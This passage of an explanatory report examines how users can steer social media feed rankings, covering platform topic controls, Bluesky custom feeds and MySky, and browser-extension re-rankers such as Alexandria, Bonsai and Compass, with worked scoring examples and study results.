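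YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, since doing so could create echo chambers. This is a reasonable explanation for the low figures. A person who rejects one video about a war may still want news of the war, but Mozilla's measure would count the next war video as a failure. It also helps explain why blocking a channel didn't work better, since other channels make similar videos. But users who did want less about a subject had no button for that, and had to use one that hardly worked.

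Volunteers for a Mozilla project were probably more dissatisfied with YouTube than most people, but random assignment makes the comparison between buttons fair. The percentages describe YouTube in 2022 and may not apply to the tools it offers now.

Weak controls can matter a great deal to a few people. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* recounts a case from a 2023 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. A Facebook user with health anxiety asked for "less of this" more than 100 times but continued to see distressing medical posts. One case can't establish how often this happens.

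### Topic lists and written requests

The newer tools let people name a subject directly, without waiting for a post about it to appear.

| Tool | What the user enters | What should change | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads, "Dear Algo" (February 2026) | A public post asking for more or less of something | The Threads feed | Three days |
| Threads, "Your Algo" (June 2026) | The same kind of request, made privately | The Threads feed | One, three or seven days |
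| Instagram, "Your Algorithm" (from December 2025) | Topics added to or removed from a list | Reels at first, and later Explore and the main feed | None reported |
| Facebook, "Your Algorithm" (October 2026) | Topics, or a request typed to a chatbot | The main feed and Reels | Extra weight for new topics is temporary |
| YouTube, "Your Custom Feed" (an experiment) | A typed request for more or less of something | Recommended videos | None reported |
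| TikTok, "Manage Topics" (from 2024) | A slider for each broad topic, such as sport or dance | The "For You" feed | None reported |

On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can change their feeds by writing a post such as "Dear algo, show me more posts about podcasts", and anyone who reposts it gets the same change, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Reposting lets people borrow a request from someone whose taste they trust. Requests originally had to be public, so someone who wanted to avoid posts about dieting or pregnancy had to tell strangers, but users can now make requests privately.

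A request that lasts three days suits Meta's own examples, such as following a live basketball game or avoiding a television show the user hasn't caught up on, but it works badly for long-term preferences. To keep one request active all year, a user would have to make it about 120 times, or once a week with the longest setting in "Your Algo".

In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, says people can also make a change last by engaging with lots of the requested posts, which should lead the main algorithm to keep showing them. This works better for requests to see more of a topic than for requests to see less. A user who asks for more about podcasts can like the posts that arrive, but one who asks for less celebrity gossip can't react to gossip that doesn't appear, so the main algorithm may have no new information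 about that user when the three days are over.

Hayes also said that Threads would label the posts it shows because of a request. Again, this helps people check requests to see more of a topic, such as podcasts, but not requests to see less of one, such as gossip, because they can't count the posts that Threads left out.

Instagram begins with a list of topics its software has inferred. RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users* (2025) describes a panel that people open from an icon in the corner of Reels, the app's short-video feed. The panel shows sample videos for each topic. Even someone who changes nothing might learn from the list. A person who finds a celebrity's divorce high on it can see where their attention has been going and decide whether they're happy with that.

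*Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes Facebook's tool, which combines a topic list with a chatbot. After someone presses "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they disliked, and they can answer in their own words.

Meta says recommendations adapt "within the same session", according to its announcement quoted in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026). A fast response lets people see whether the software has misinterpreted their request and correct it if so. But *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook gives a newly added interest extra weight only for a limited period, so a strong effect on the first day may not last.

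### What the user can't ask for

A simple model of a topic request adds one term to the engagement formula:

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_{a} w_a\,p_a(u,i)+b\,t(u,i)$$

Here $t(u,i)$ is 1 if the post is about the topic the user named and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the size of the boost, or of the penalty if the user asked for less of that topic.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of three posts, the quarrel is about mortgage rates, the explainer is about choosing a mortgage, and the boost or penalty is 0.5.

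| Request | The quarrel | A friend's news | The explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| More about mortgages | 1.40 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Less about mortgages | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.32 |

Asking for more mortgage posts moves the explainer above the friend's news, but the quarrel stays on top. A larger boost wouldn't move the explainer above the quarrel, because both posts are about mortgages and get the same boost, so the gap between their scores stays at 0.72. Asking for fewer mortgage posts puts the friend's news above the quarrel, but it also pushes the explainer further down. A topic setting can change how much of a subject someone sees, but predicted engagement still determines which posts about that subject come first.

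A real platform might multiply the scores of matching posts, which would leave the order among those posts unchanged too. It might also retrieve extra posts on the topic, which re-ranking alone can't do.

Written requests could get around the problem if the software could act on more than topics. The viewer in the example doesn't object to mortgages and would do better to ask for fewer arguments. Ammon News suggests that a Threads user might ask for "less stressful news". The software would then have to identify which news is stressful, and perhaps which news this reader finds stressful. Participants in the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues expected that one of the main obstacles to such tools would be giving an AI assistant enough information about posts. In a statement reproduced by the Civic Tech Field Guide, Instagram calls topics "only the start" and says it is working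 on requests for people, moods and types of content.

Even if a system interpreted every request correctly, the company would still set the underlying goal. In the formula, the user supplies the topic, while the company chooses $b$ and all the engagement weights. None of these tools is presented as a way to reduce the weight on replies or to rank posts by whether the user would later call them worth the time.

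This matters more when the company's interests diverge from the user's. Instagram says in the same statement that it is in its "best interest as a business" to let people shape the app, which is plausible because someone who gets more of what they asked for may come back more often. The interests diverge when a request makes the feed better but visits shorter. A company that judges its tools by activity would have a reason to give such requests a small $b$ or an early expiry, and users would find it hard to tell. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* notes that its models and the signals they use change frequently, so a user who sees more of an unwanted topic this week can't know whether the request has worn off or something else has changed.

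Researchers could find out with a test like Mozilla's. They could have volunteers submit the same requests, secretly withhold a random half of the requests, and compare the feeds after an hour, a week and a month. Tech and Social Cohesion cites a 2025 research system whose users felt more satisfied and in control when they could type requests, but controls that do nothing can also produce that feeling, so measuring satisfaction alone wouldn't be enough.

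### Why so few people use the controls

According to Cunningham and colleagues, at most a few percent of users on most platforms use any ranking control other than following accounts. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of its ranked feed. Young people rarely changed their settings on Meta's apps, and some said in the company's surveys that trying to change their notifications was "overwhelming".

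One explanation is that people don't want control. Social Media Today, a trade site, argued this about Instagram's topic list, saying that most users "just want to log on and start scrolling". People often open these apps to rest, and adjusting a feed is work. They may also like the feed they already get. If so, the surveys and policy debates that show demand for control reflect a wish to have the option, not a plan to use it.

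The other explanation is that platforms hide the controls or make them too weak to be worth using. Some platforms have tried introducing controls at sign-up, prompting people to use them at certain moments, or placing them on every post. One platform found that such changes could raise participation as much as tenfold. The people who began using the controls presumably wanted them already, so the earlier rate of use must have understated demand.

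Both explanations can be partly right. If 1% of users had used a control before, a tenfold rise would still leave 90% who hadn't. The rise shows that placement matters a lot, but it doesn't show that most people would adjust their feeds if it were easy.

Meta's figures on hiding like counts better illustrate how much a default can matter. An internal document from 2021, which later appeared in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, compared two versions of the setting. When people had to opt in, 0.72% hid like counts. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden, nearly 50 times the opt-in share.

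The 35% may include people who never noticed the default or didn't care about it. If the two groups had similar preferences, the share who wanted the counts hidden is between 0.72% and 35%.

The remaining 65% turned the counts back on, which is evidence that people do sometimes change settings. They did so after Meta removed something they were used to seeing. A user who has never asked for less outrage has no similar prompt, because nothing has visibly disappeared from the feed. Hiding like counts also changes how posts look without changing which ones appear, so the exact numbers may not apply to topic settings.

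People stop using controls that have little effect. Someone who presses "not interested" a few times and keeps seeing the same kind of video learns that the button isn't worth pressing. The company's statistics then show low use, which looks like a lack of interest in the controls.

A low rate of use can also understate a control's value. A person who muted an ex-partner's name three years ago may not count as a user of the mute control this month, though it still hides posts containing that name. Companies would learn more by asking how much worse the feed becomes for such people when the control stops working.

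Take-up of a few percent is poor evidence that people are content with the company's choices, because the controls were often hard to find and, in the one large independent test, mostly weak. Low take-up is better evidence that optional settings won't change most people's feeds. Chatbots may not change this much. Workshop participants thought people could use plain language to express wishes too varied for any menu, but doubted that those who won't press a button would write full sentences.

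The law could require stronger controls, even if it couldn't make people use them. A model bill from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, quoted in Tech and Social Cohesion, would require platforms to take "all reasonable steps" to make the feed consistent with what users ask for. Regulators would need something like the withheld-request test to enforce this, because the existence of a chatbot doesn't show whether the ranking follows users' requests.

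Some people who use the controls would prefer a different kind of choice. A writer for The Markup describes going through their son's YouTube page and choosing "Don't recommend channel" on one objectionable video after another. The writer would much prefer to choose among whole recommendation systems, such as a "hate-free" one or one run by Numberphile, a mathematics channel the boy already likes.

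## Feeds built by third parties

Under a middleware system, the platform would still store the posts and accounts, but companies, charities or hobbyists would supply the rankings. The parent who wanted a YouTube recommender run by Numberphile was asking for middleware. Mike Masnick, Francis Fukuyama, Daphne Keller and others developed the idea between 2019 and 2021, and *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) summarises it.

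A ranking service would read the platform's posts through an open protocol, rank them by its own formula and return the list. A moderation service would read the same posts and report which ones break its rules. For example, a civil rights organisation could offer a ranking that reflects its concern with racial justice, and a news organisation could add fact-checks.

The main hoped-for benefit of middleware is competition among ranking services. On an ordinary platform, people who dislike the ranking can escape it completely only by leaving and giving up their friends and followers there. Middleware would let them change the ranking service and keep those connections. If switching is easy, a service that fills feeds with quarrels should lose users to one that doesn't, and nobody has to decide which ranking is best for everyone. Supporters also think governments would find it harder to suppress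 speech if they couldn't do it by pressuring a few companies.

Third-party feeds can work only if people know about them and the feeds are good enough to switch to. Zhou and colleagues say it is unclear whether outsiders could match a large platform's ranking, or why they would take on the work and cost of trying.

Bluesky, a text-based social network with more than 45 million accounts, is the first to test the idea on a large scale. In *Algorithmic choice*, the company promised "an open marketplace of algorithms", and in May 2023 it launched custom feeds, which anyone can build and anyone else can add to their app. Users have since made more than 100,000.

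### How a custom feed works

AT Protocol's *Write a Custom Feed* is a tutorial for the open protocol that Bluesky runs on. It shows how to build a feed called "goblin-mode" from posts that mention goblins, gremlins, wizards or chaos. The builder or a feed-building service runs the feed's server, which follows a live stream of public posts, saves the address of each post that contains one of those words, and keeps the newest 1,000 addresses.

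When someone opens the feed, five things happen:

1. The app sends Bluesky's servers a request for the goblin feed.
2. Bluesky's servers look up the feed's public record to find out which server hosts it.
3. They send that server a request for posts, signed with a key that belongs to the user's account.
4. The feed's server returns a list of up to 100 post addresses, in order, with no text or pictures.
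5. Bluesky's servers fetch those posts, add details such as authors' names and like counts, and send everything to the app, which displays it.

Of the stages described earlier, the builder controls retrieval, scoring and re-ranking, and Bluesky controls moderation and display. The builder can draw on any public post, but Bluesky can remove posts from the list afterwards. The website of the popular feed For You, *Most Liked Custom Feed on Bluesky*, has a page where users can see which recommended posts their app filtered out or hid.

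Each request shows the builder which account sent it, how many posts to return and how far down the list the person has scrolled. The goblin feed gives everyone the same list, so it doesn't need the account, but the tutorial's program records it anyway. Someone who runs a feed about a medical condition could log who opens it and when.

A personalised feed uses the user's account to look up their public activity. For You is a Bluesky feed that a hobbyist known as Spacecowboy runs from a gaming PC at home. It finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows other posts they have liked recently. This requires no special access because likes on Bluesky are public.

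The request doesn't show what the person does after the list is returned, such as which posts they open or how long they spend on them. One builder told Zhou and colleagues that builders used to know only that a user had liked a post and loaded the feed at about the same time, so they had to guess whether the two were connected. Bluesky's app can now send the feed's server some of a user's reactions. According to AT Protocol's *Custom Feeds*, these include likes, reposts and shares, and builders can choose whether to collect them.

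The interviewees disagreed about how much of the gap this closes. The same builder said Bluesky now sends the fine-grained data it uses for Discover, its own personalised feed. The developer of a tool that hosts thousands of feeds said Discover could collect data on clicks and views that outsiders couldn't. Zhou and colleagues recruited people in April and October 2025, so the two may have been describing Bluesky at different times. In any case, most builders lack the skills to use such data.

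People with the skills can use the data to run experiments. In *serving the for you feed*, Spacecowboy describes testing two versions of the ranking for more than a month. The new version raised presses of "show more" from 41,425 to 43,795 and cut presses of "show less" from 169,848 to 160,938. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of academic posts, notes that researchers studying ranking on a central platform often need the company's cooperation or have to simulate a platform. On Bluesky, they can build a feed and see how people use it.

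### How many people use the feeds

In January 2026, Zhou and colleagues collected data on 88,302 custom feeds made by 41,955 people. Bluesky doesn't publish who pins or opens a feed, so the researchers counted everyone who had liked a feed as a subscriber. They broke down the 49,069 feeds with at least one like, and the table's last column extends the breakdown to all the feeds.

| Likes for the feed | Share of feeds with at least one like | Share of all feeds |
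|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.4% |
| 1 to 10 | 77.0% | 42.8% |
| 11 to 100 | 20.2% | 11.2% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The median feed had 3 subscribers by this measure. That figure seems to leave out feeds with no likes, because the mean reported with it, 26.9, is correct only without them. With them included, the median is probably 1. Only 121 feeds, about one in 730, had more than 1,000 subscribers.

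Likes are a poor measure of subscribers, however. People can like a feed once and never open it again, or read it every day without liking it. About 72,000 people loaded For You each day in April 2026, while bskycheck's *Top Bluesky Custom Feeds This Week*, an unofficial tracker, counted 53,800 total likes for it in November.

The totals also suggest that likes greatly understate the use of custom feeds. Zhou and colleagues counted 1.3 million likes for all custom feeds together, while Graze's *Better, Together* (2026) reports that a single feed-building service had sent posts to 12 million people in 21 months. The 12 million may include many who opened a feed only once.

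Zhou and colleagues also found that 78.8% of feeds had no active consumers, whom they define as people who have liked the feed and at least one of its 500 most recent posts. A feed with no likes can't have active consumers under this definition. Among feeds with at least one like, the share without active consumers works out to about 62%. The definition excludes people who read without liking anything but includes people who liked a post after finding it elsewhere on Bluesky.

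Many of these feeds are probably abandoned experiments, but a feed with few users isn't always a failure. Adam Wiggins built one only for himself. It ranks posts with a model trained on his past likes, and he was delighted by how easily he could make it fit his needs. The figures show that few of the 88,302 feeds have enough users to be serious rivals to Discover, but they are weaker evidence about whether small feeds are useful.

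### Keyword rules and unpaid work

Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 people who had built feeds, 21 of whom had used a feed-building tool, and two people who had developed such tools. The best-known tools include SkyFeed, created by a German developer called redsolver. It makes feeds from keyword patterns or lists of accounts, according to Bluesky's *Featured Community Project*. Graze's *Bluesky Custom Feeds* advertises a visual editor that requires no code, and Graze can also rank posts with machine learning.

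All but one of the 24 builders used keyword rules, and earlier research found that keyword-based feeds were the most common kind across the network. Zhou and colleagues couldn't confirm this for the 88,302 feeds in their own study. They tried to classify the feeds with a language model but gave up because there was too little information about how most of them work.

A keyword rule is cruder than a personalised ranking. In the three-post example, a feed built on the word "mortgage" would show the quarrel and the explainer, with the newer one first, and leave out the friend's news. Spammers can also get into such a feed by adding popular hashtags to their advertisements. Some builders accept posts only from approved accounts, which keeps spam out but requires them to maintain a list.

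Builders differ in how much they want to manage their feeds. Some set a rule, leave it alone and judge the feed by whether it finds good posts. Others run their feed as a community, welcoming new members and settling disputes. One compared the role to being a librarian who makes sure nobody is yelling and the books go back on the shelves. Another had sent thousands of messages telling people about the feed and helping them set up their accounts, and admitted that this couldn't continue.

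Almost all feed builders work unpaid. The builder of one of Bluesky's largest news feeds estimated that the feed had earned $2,000 to $3,000 from advertising in a year, and gave about half of that to other projects. Builders also get little guidance from readers, who can't contact them through the feed and seldom do so elsewhere.

Posts in feeds whose builders had recently posted there drew a median of about 12 likes, reposts and replies, compared with 1.6 in other feeds. A builder's involvement may increase engagement, but builders may also find it easier to stay interested in a feed that is already active.

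The interviews mainly cover successful feeds. Ten of the 24 builders had a feed with at least 1,000 likes, which is extremely rare on Bluesky. Zhou and colleagues didn't interview any subscribers, so the study provides little evidence about whether people feel more in control when they use a custom feed.

Subscribers have to trust whoever runs the feed. One builder turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another pointed out that a builder could sell a feed without anyone knowing. The tools that host feeds can also be sold, and each may host thousands of them. Cook (2026), in *Flipboard acquires Portland startup Graze in bid to ‘re-orient the attention economy’*, reports that Flipboard, which makes a news-reading app, bought Graze in August 2026.

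Users can leave a feed if they notice that it has changed. Builders could publish their exact rules to let people check them, but that would also help spammers. Zhou and colleagues suggest that builders instead show examples of posts the feed includes and posts it leaves out.

### MySky

MySky is an attempt to give an independent feed the full machinery of a large platform and let users adjust it. Jonathan Stray, one of the researchers behind the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University built it to run on Bluesky. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) shows its settings panel, which lays out the feed's three stages in order.

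Users first decide where the posts come from. In the panel shown, 30% come from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts have liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked before, and 25% from popular posts across Bluesky. Users can also limit the feed to the last few hours or extend it to a week.

The four shares must add up to 100%, so raising one lowers the others. If a woman raises the share for accounts she follows from 30% to 50%, the other three shares must fall by a total of 20 points. If they shrink in proportion, posts liked by the accounts she follows drop from 20% to about 14%, and the other two sources from 25% to about 18% each.

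The four sliders set shares of a pool that has room for only so many posts. Independent sliders would hide that limit. A user who set all four to the maximum would get the same mix as one who set all four to the minimum, because only the proportions matter. With shares, someone who wants more from friends has to decide what to see less of.

MySky then ranks the posts, so the mix people see can differ from the shares. Popular posts can take more than a quarter of the top places if they score well. MySky scores each post on how likely the user is to engage with it and on how constructive it is, and gives each score a default weight of 0.5.

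The three posts from earlier can show what the weights do. Suppose they keep their engagement scores and have constructiveness scores of 0.10 for the quarrel, 0.60 for the friend's news and 0.80 for the explainer.

| Weights (engagement, constructiveness) | The quarrel | A friend's news | The explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

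At the default weights, the friend's news moves just above the quarrel. If the user gives constructiveness more weight, the explainer comes first and the quarrel last. The topic settings on Instagram and Facebook don't let users adjust the ranking this way.

MySky's makers still decide what goes into the two scores. One slider covers every kind of engagement, so a user can't reduce the effect of replies without also reducing that of likes. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (2026) explains that the constructiveness score uses Jigsaw's software to reward traits such as reasoning and penalise others such as toxicity, much as one of the rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did.

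In AT Protocol's *MySky*, Stray writes that the Challenge showed bridging feeds reduce affective polarization. This slightly overstates the result, because only the bridging ranker that also demoted toxic posts had a significant effect by itself. MySky also demotes toxic posts, but it gives predicted engagement equal weight by default, and people choose MySky for themselves. The trial didn't test either condition.

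In the last stage, MySky penalizes repeated authors and repeated topics. The author penalty resembles the one X applies. The topic penalty keeps one big news story from filling the feed, though someone following an election closely might prefer that. A panel labelled "Why Am I Seeing This?" shows where each post came from and how the scores and penalties affected its place.

In August, Stray reported that MySky had more than 60,000 daily active users (*GreenEarth is now MySky*, 2026). This is the project's own count, and it includes everyone who uses the feed, whether or not they have ever moved a slider. Stray and DiResta publish the code and encourage other builders to copy it, but analysing every post on the network costs thousands of dollars a month, and Stray recommends that most builders connect to MySky's service instead.

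### Choice when most people keep the default

Bluesky gives new users a few default feeds, which they can swap for others, according to Bluesky's *Algorithmic Choice with Custom Feeds* (2023). For example, users can make the chronological feed their main one and remove Discover, as Suder explains in *A complete guide to Bluesky* (2024). But one feed builder told Zhou and colleagues that newcomers don't know they can subscribe to custom feeds, and another complained that the page for finding them shows new accounts the same top feeds as two years earlier, all in English.

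We can only estimate how many people keep the default feeds. About a million accounts like something on Bluesky each day, which Spacecowboy considers the best available proxy for the number of active users. By that measure, For You reaches about 7% of active users and MySky about 6%. The true shares are probably lower, because many people read without liking anything. Thousands of smaller feeds add to the total, and the same person may use both For You and Discover. Most people probably spend most of their time on the defaults, but we can't confirm this from public data.

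Users who switch feeds gain real control, because they get a different ranking whatever anyone else does and can drop it the next day. Someone who picks MySky and never touches the sliders has still chosen who sets the ranking criteria, as has someone who tries several feeds and goes back to Discover. But someone who has never heard of the alternatives hasn't made that choice. Bluesky sets the criteria for that person, much as X does for its users, even though 100,000 other feeds exist.

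Competition between feeds should put less pressure on the default feed than competition between shops puts on prices. Supporters of middleware could argue that people who switch feeds also help those who never do, as careful shoppers can keep prices down for everyone. But a shop loses a sale when a shopper goes elsewhere, while someone who leaves Discover for For You is still on Bluesky. Switching is easy for users because they stay on the platform, and for the same reason Bluesky loses much less than the shop does.

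For You has put visible pressure on other builders. Graze credits For You with setting the standard for its own work on personalised ranking, and wants every builder to be able to offer something similar.

As Zhou and colleagues were finishing their paper, For You became the most-liked custom feed. They take this to suggest that the most popular feeds in an open system still reproduce the personalised algorithms of central platforms. For You does use similar signals, since it relies on likes, but it gives people more control because they had to seek it out and can check on its website which of their own likes led to a post. If many people freely choose a ranking based on likes, competition is giving them what they currently want, which may not be what they would endorse on reflection.

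Bluesky could help more people choose custom feeds by recommending ones that suit their interests. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this would create a new central power, because whoever ranked the feeds would influence which ones people find. Asking new users to pick from a short list would raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

Another approach is to help people build their own feeds. Princeton University's *What happens when social media users take back control?* describes Bonsai, a tool that 15 Bluesky users tried for an average of 12 days. Most enjoyed being able to curate their feeds, but they found building one from scratch took a lot of effort.

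Bluesky is testing Attie, an AI assistant that could reduce the effort of building a feed. By the end of March 2026, 142,695 Bluesky users had blocked Attie's account and 2,259 had followed it, according to MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app*. Some of the blocks came from shared lists that automatically block AI accounts, so those blocks reflect hostility to AI in general more than a judgment on this way of building feeds.

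All of this depends on Bluesky's decision to make its posts and likes available to outsiders. DiResta and Stray hope to bring MySky to other platforms, but few have opened their ranking to third parties. Without that access, an independent ranker can only work with the posts the platform's software has already selected.

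## Re-ranking posts on the user's own device

X and YouTube don't let outsiders supply rankings the way Bluesky does, but they have to send posts to the user's computer, where software can reorder them before they appear on the screen. Researchers have done this with browser extensions, which are small programs added to a browser such as Chrome. An extension that uses a language model can also reorder posts according to goals the user describes in words.

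### How an extension reorders a feed

When someone opens X in a browser, the page requests posts and X's servers return about 35 of them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, describe a browser extension that intercepts this reply. The extension replaces the browser function that handles these requests with its own version, which holds the reply while the extension reads the posts, obtains a score for each and reorders them. It then passes the edited reply to the page, which displays the posts in X's usual design.

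Piccardi and colleagues used this method in their experiment on hostile posts, and Stray and colleagues used a similar one for their five rankers. The method could also let users choose the scoring rules themselves.

Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, describe an extension for X that gives users this choice. It offers a library of 78 values, such as usefulness, honesty and cheerfulness, taken from six existing lists. Users can promote or demote any value, with a weight between 0.1 and 1. A language model then rates how strongly each post expresses each chosen value, from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong), and the extension adds up the results:

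$$s_i=\sum_{v} w_v\,r_{i,v}$$

Here $r_{i,v}$ is the rating of post $i$ for value $v$, and $w_v$ is the user's weight for that value. The formula has the same form as a platform's value model, but it uses ratings of the post instead of predicted reactions, and the user sets the weights. Suppose a user promotes usefulness and true friendship and demotes offensive content, and the model rates the three posts from earlier.

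| Post | Usefulness (weight 1) | True friendship (weight 0.6) | Offensive content (weight −0.8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The quarrel | 1 | 0 | 2 | −0.6 |
| A friend's news | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| The explainer | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The explainer ranks first by a narrow margin. If the model had rated its usefulness 1, its score would be 1.0 and the friend's news would rank first. The three-point scale also makes the ranking crude for anyone who chooses few values. With only one value, every post gets one of three scores, and the weight can't separate posts with the same score.

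To check the ratings, Kolluri and colleagues had five people label posts for 12 of the values. The model's labels matched theirs on whether a value was present 81% of the time, so in a batch of 70 posts it would mislabel about 13 for each value. Its ratings were still closer to the average human rating than individual raters' were. Some of the error therefore reflects disagreement among people over what "wisdom" or "restraint" looks like in a post, which a better model wouldn't remove.

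The user's device reorders the posts, but a server usually rates them. Alexandria sends each post to the researchers' server, which passes it to a model run by OpenAI. Piccardi and colleagues note that processing posts in the browser may protect privacy better, but that large models tend to need a server.

### The posts that never arrive

An extension can only reorder the posts the platform has sent. X uses its own formula to choose the 35 posts it sends from a few thousand candidates. The explainer ranked last under every pair of positive engagement weights, so X may not send it, in which case no setting in Alexandria can make it appear in the feed.

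Alexandria gets a somewhat larger pool, about 70 posts, by scrolling through the feed before the user sees it. If 4% of the posts X sends someone are the kind they want, the pool will contain about three of them. The extension can put those three at the top, but the fourth post will be something else regardless of the weights the user sets.

An extension can demote posts using only what the platform has already sent. Inserting posts collected elsewhere is harder, because someone has to find them and make sure their buttons work. Extensions therefore suit people who want to see less of some posts better than people who want posts the platform doesn't send.

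The alternative is to ignore the platform's selection and fetch a separate pool of posts, as feed builders do on Bluesky. The feed-building tool Bonsai gathers up to 100 posts from the past 96 hours from each source the user approves, and checks for new ones every half hour. Ten sources busy enough to reach that limit would supply 1,000 posts, about 14 times as many as Alexandria has available. Bonsai runs on a server, so it isn't an on-device re-ranker, but it too is meant for people who want a feed to follow their own aims.

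### Putting a feed into words

Bonsai (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) turns a written description into a feed. A language model reads the description and suggests accounts, searches and other feeds to draw on, along with lists of what to include and what to limit. After the user edits these suggestions, the model scores each post from 0 to 10 against the lists, and Bonsai drops those that score 0. The user also decides how much relevance, recency and popularity count. Popularity is a weighted count of likes, replies and reposts, so users can still choose to rank partly by engagement.

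A mute list or a topic slider could not have handled some of the requests. One person wanted to see research posts, but not political posts, from the people they followed, and was pleased with the result.

Six of the 15 users, however, were disappointed with their first feed, and either stopped using it or built another. One of them had asked for local accounts, but Bonsai has no data on where accounts are located. Five users were satisfied at once and made few changes, and four put in a lot of work and thought it worthwhile. All but one of the users were academics, and the study had no comparison feed.

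The researchers also had seven people judge posts against the users' instructions. The judges rated 70% of the posts relevant and said 7% should have been excluded. At that rate, a feed of 30 posts would include about two that the user had asked not to see.

People often leave out things that matter to them when they describe the feed they want, so a feed can disappoint them even when the model follows their description. Popowski, Wu and colleagues call this the articulation gap, and in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) they tested whether an interview could close it. They asked 400 Americans to describe a feed they would like. A language model then interviewed about half of them, asking what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it and what qualities the posts should have. The others got written advice covering similar points and wrote a second description themselves. Everyone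 then rated the top 20 posts from their first and second feeds, which the system drew from a fixed collection of 20,000 Bluesky posts.

Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed from the interview, 29% preferred the one from their original description and the rest had no preference. Among those who only got advice, the split was 33% to 28%, which could easily be chance. This suggests that people mostly didn't improve their feed just by trying again, which matters because the interview always came second.

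The interview questions could be very simple. One person had asked for news of "my community" without saying where that was. Another had asked for sports and received mostly soccer, which was fixed by asking which leagues they followed.

People liked slightly more of the posts in the interview feed than in the original (56% compared with 50%) and disliked slightly fewer (22% compared with 28%). In a list of 20, that is about one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked. The interview also seems to have made people harder to please, because people who had been interviewed gave lower ratings even to posts based on their original description. The interview may have helped them discover what they wanted, or it may have created some of those wants.

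More detail can also make a feed worse. Some people found the interview feed repetitive, and one Star Wars fan got posts that seemed unrelated to Star Wars. Each extra condition rules out more posts, so a precise request can run out of matches even in a pool of 20,000. An extension with 70 posts would run out of matches much sooner.

### Asking people while they scroll

Both approaches ask people to describe the feed they want before they use it, but people's wishes may change or become clear only when they see something they dislike. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents an extension that instead asks people about their preferences as they watch YouTube Shorts, which shows one short video after another. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, the extension may suggest a preference to avoid video games. If it is unclear whether a video fits an existing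 preference, the extension asks the user.

Compass also gets around the limit on what the platform sends by misleading its recommender. When fewer than 6% of recent videos match something the user wants more of, the extension searches for such videos, then watches and likes them in a background tab. YouTube's recommender treats this activity as the user's own and should send more of the same. If the recommendations are slow to change, Compass inserts a suitable video directly. It also removes videos the user wants to avoid before they appear.

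Barua and colleagues gave Compass to eight people and a reduced version to seven. With the reduced version, people had to write preferences on a separate page, and YouTube received simulated behaviour only when they created a preference or pressed a button. Videos that people had asked to see more of made up 49% of the feed and 59% of watch time with Compass, compared with 20% and 21% with the reduced version.

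The watch-time result mostly follows from which videos people were shown. If they had watched every video for the same length of time, the shares of watch time would have been 49% and 20%, not far from the actual figures. Compass users felt more in control but were not significantly more likely to consider their time well spent. The two versions kept out unwanted videos about equally well.

The largest difference was in how often people refined their preferences. Compass users did so 92 times in total, and users of the reduced version did so once. Some difference was inevitable because Compass prompted people to refine their preferences, but one person with the reduced version forgot that it existed, which is a serious problem for any tool that depends on people visiting a settings page.

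The studies of the four systems measured different things over different periods.

| System | People and length of use | What people reported | What they did | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandria, interviews | 12 people, up to 45 minutes | Satisfaction; ten preferred the full library | Not measured | A shorter list of values |
| Alexandria, experiment | 257 people, ten minutes | Values they couldn't find | Values chosen; feeds re-ranked about seven times each | Shorter lists of values |
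| Bonsai | 15 people, median of 11 days | Satisfaction and effort, in interviews | Feeds built, edited and opened | Nothing |
| Feed Elicitation | 400 people, one session of about 40 minutes | Ratings of feeds and posts; workload | Not measured | Their own first description |
| Compass | 15 people, up to five half-hour sessions in ten days | Control, time well spent, ease of use | Watch time and changes to preferences | A version without prompts or automatic steering |

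No participant used any of these systems for longer than 25 days, and none of the studies compared a feed built from stated aims with a large platform's ordinary feed in a controlled test. The satisfaction results also call for caution, since people can feel in control of a setting that does nothing. The Feed Elicitation study has the most convincing satisfaction results, because it showed people both feeds in random order and asked about individual posts.

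The Alexandria experiment offers mixed evidence on the worry that people ask only for worthy things. Nearly three quarters of those with the full library promoted "knowledge, informativeness", though it was one of five values that everyone in that group saw first. But they also wanted lighter content. On average, they gave "cheerful" a higher weight than wisdom or accuracy, although the differences were within the margin of error.

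### The case for replacing tracking

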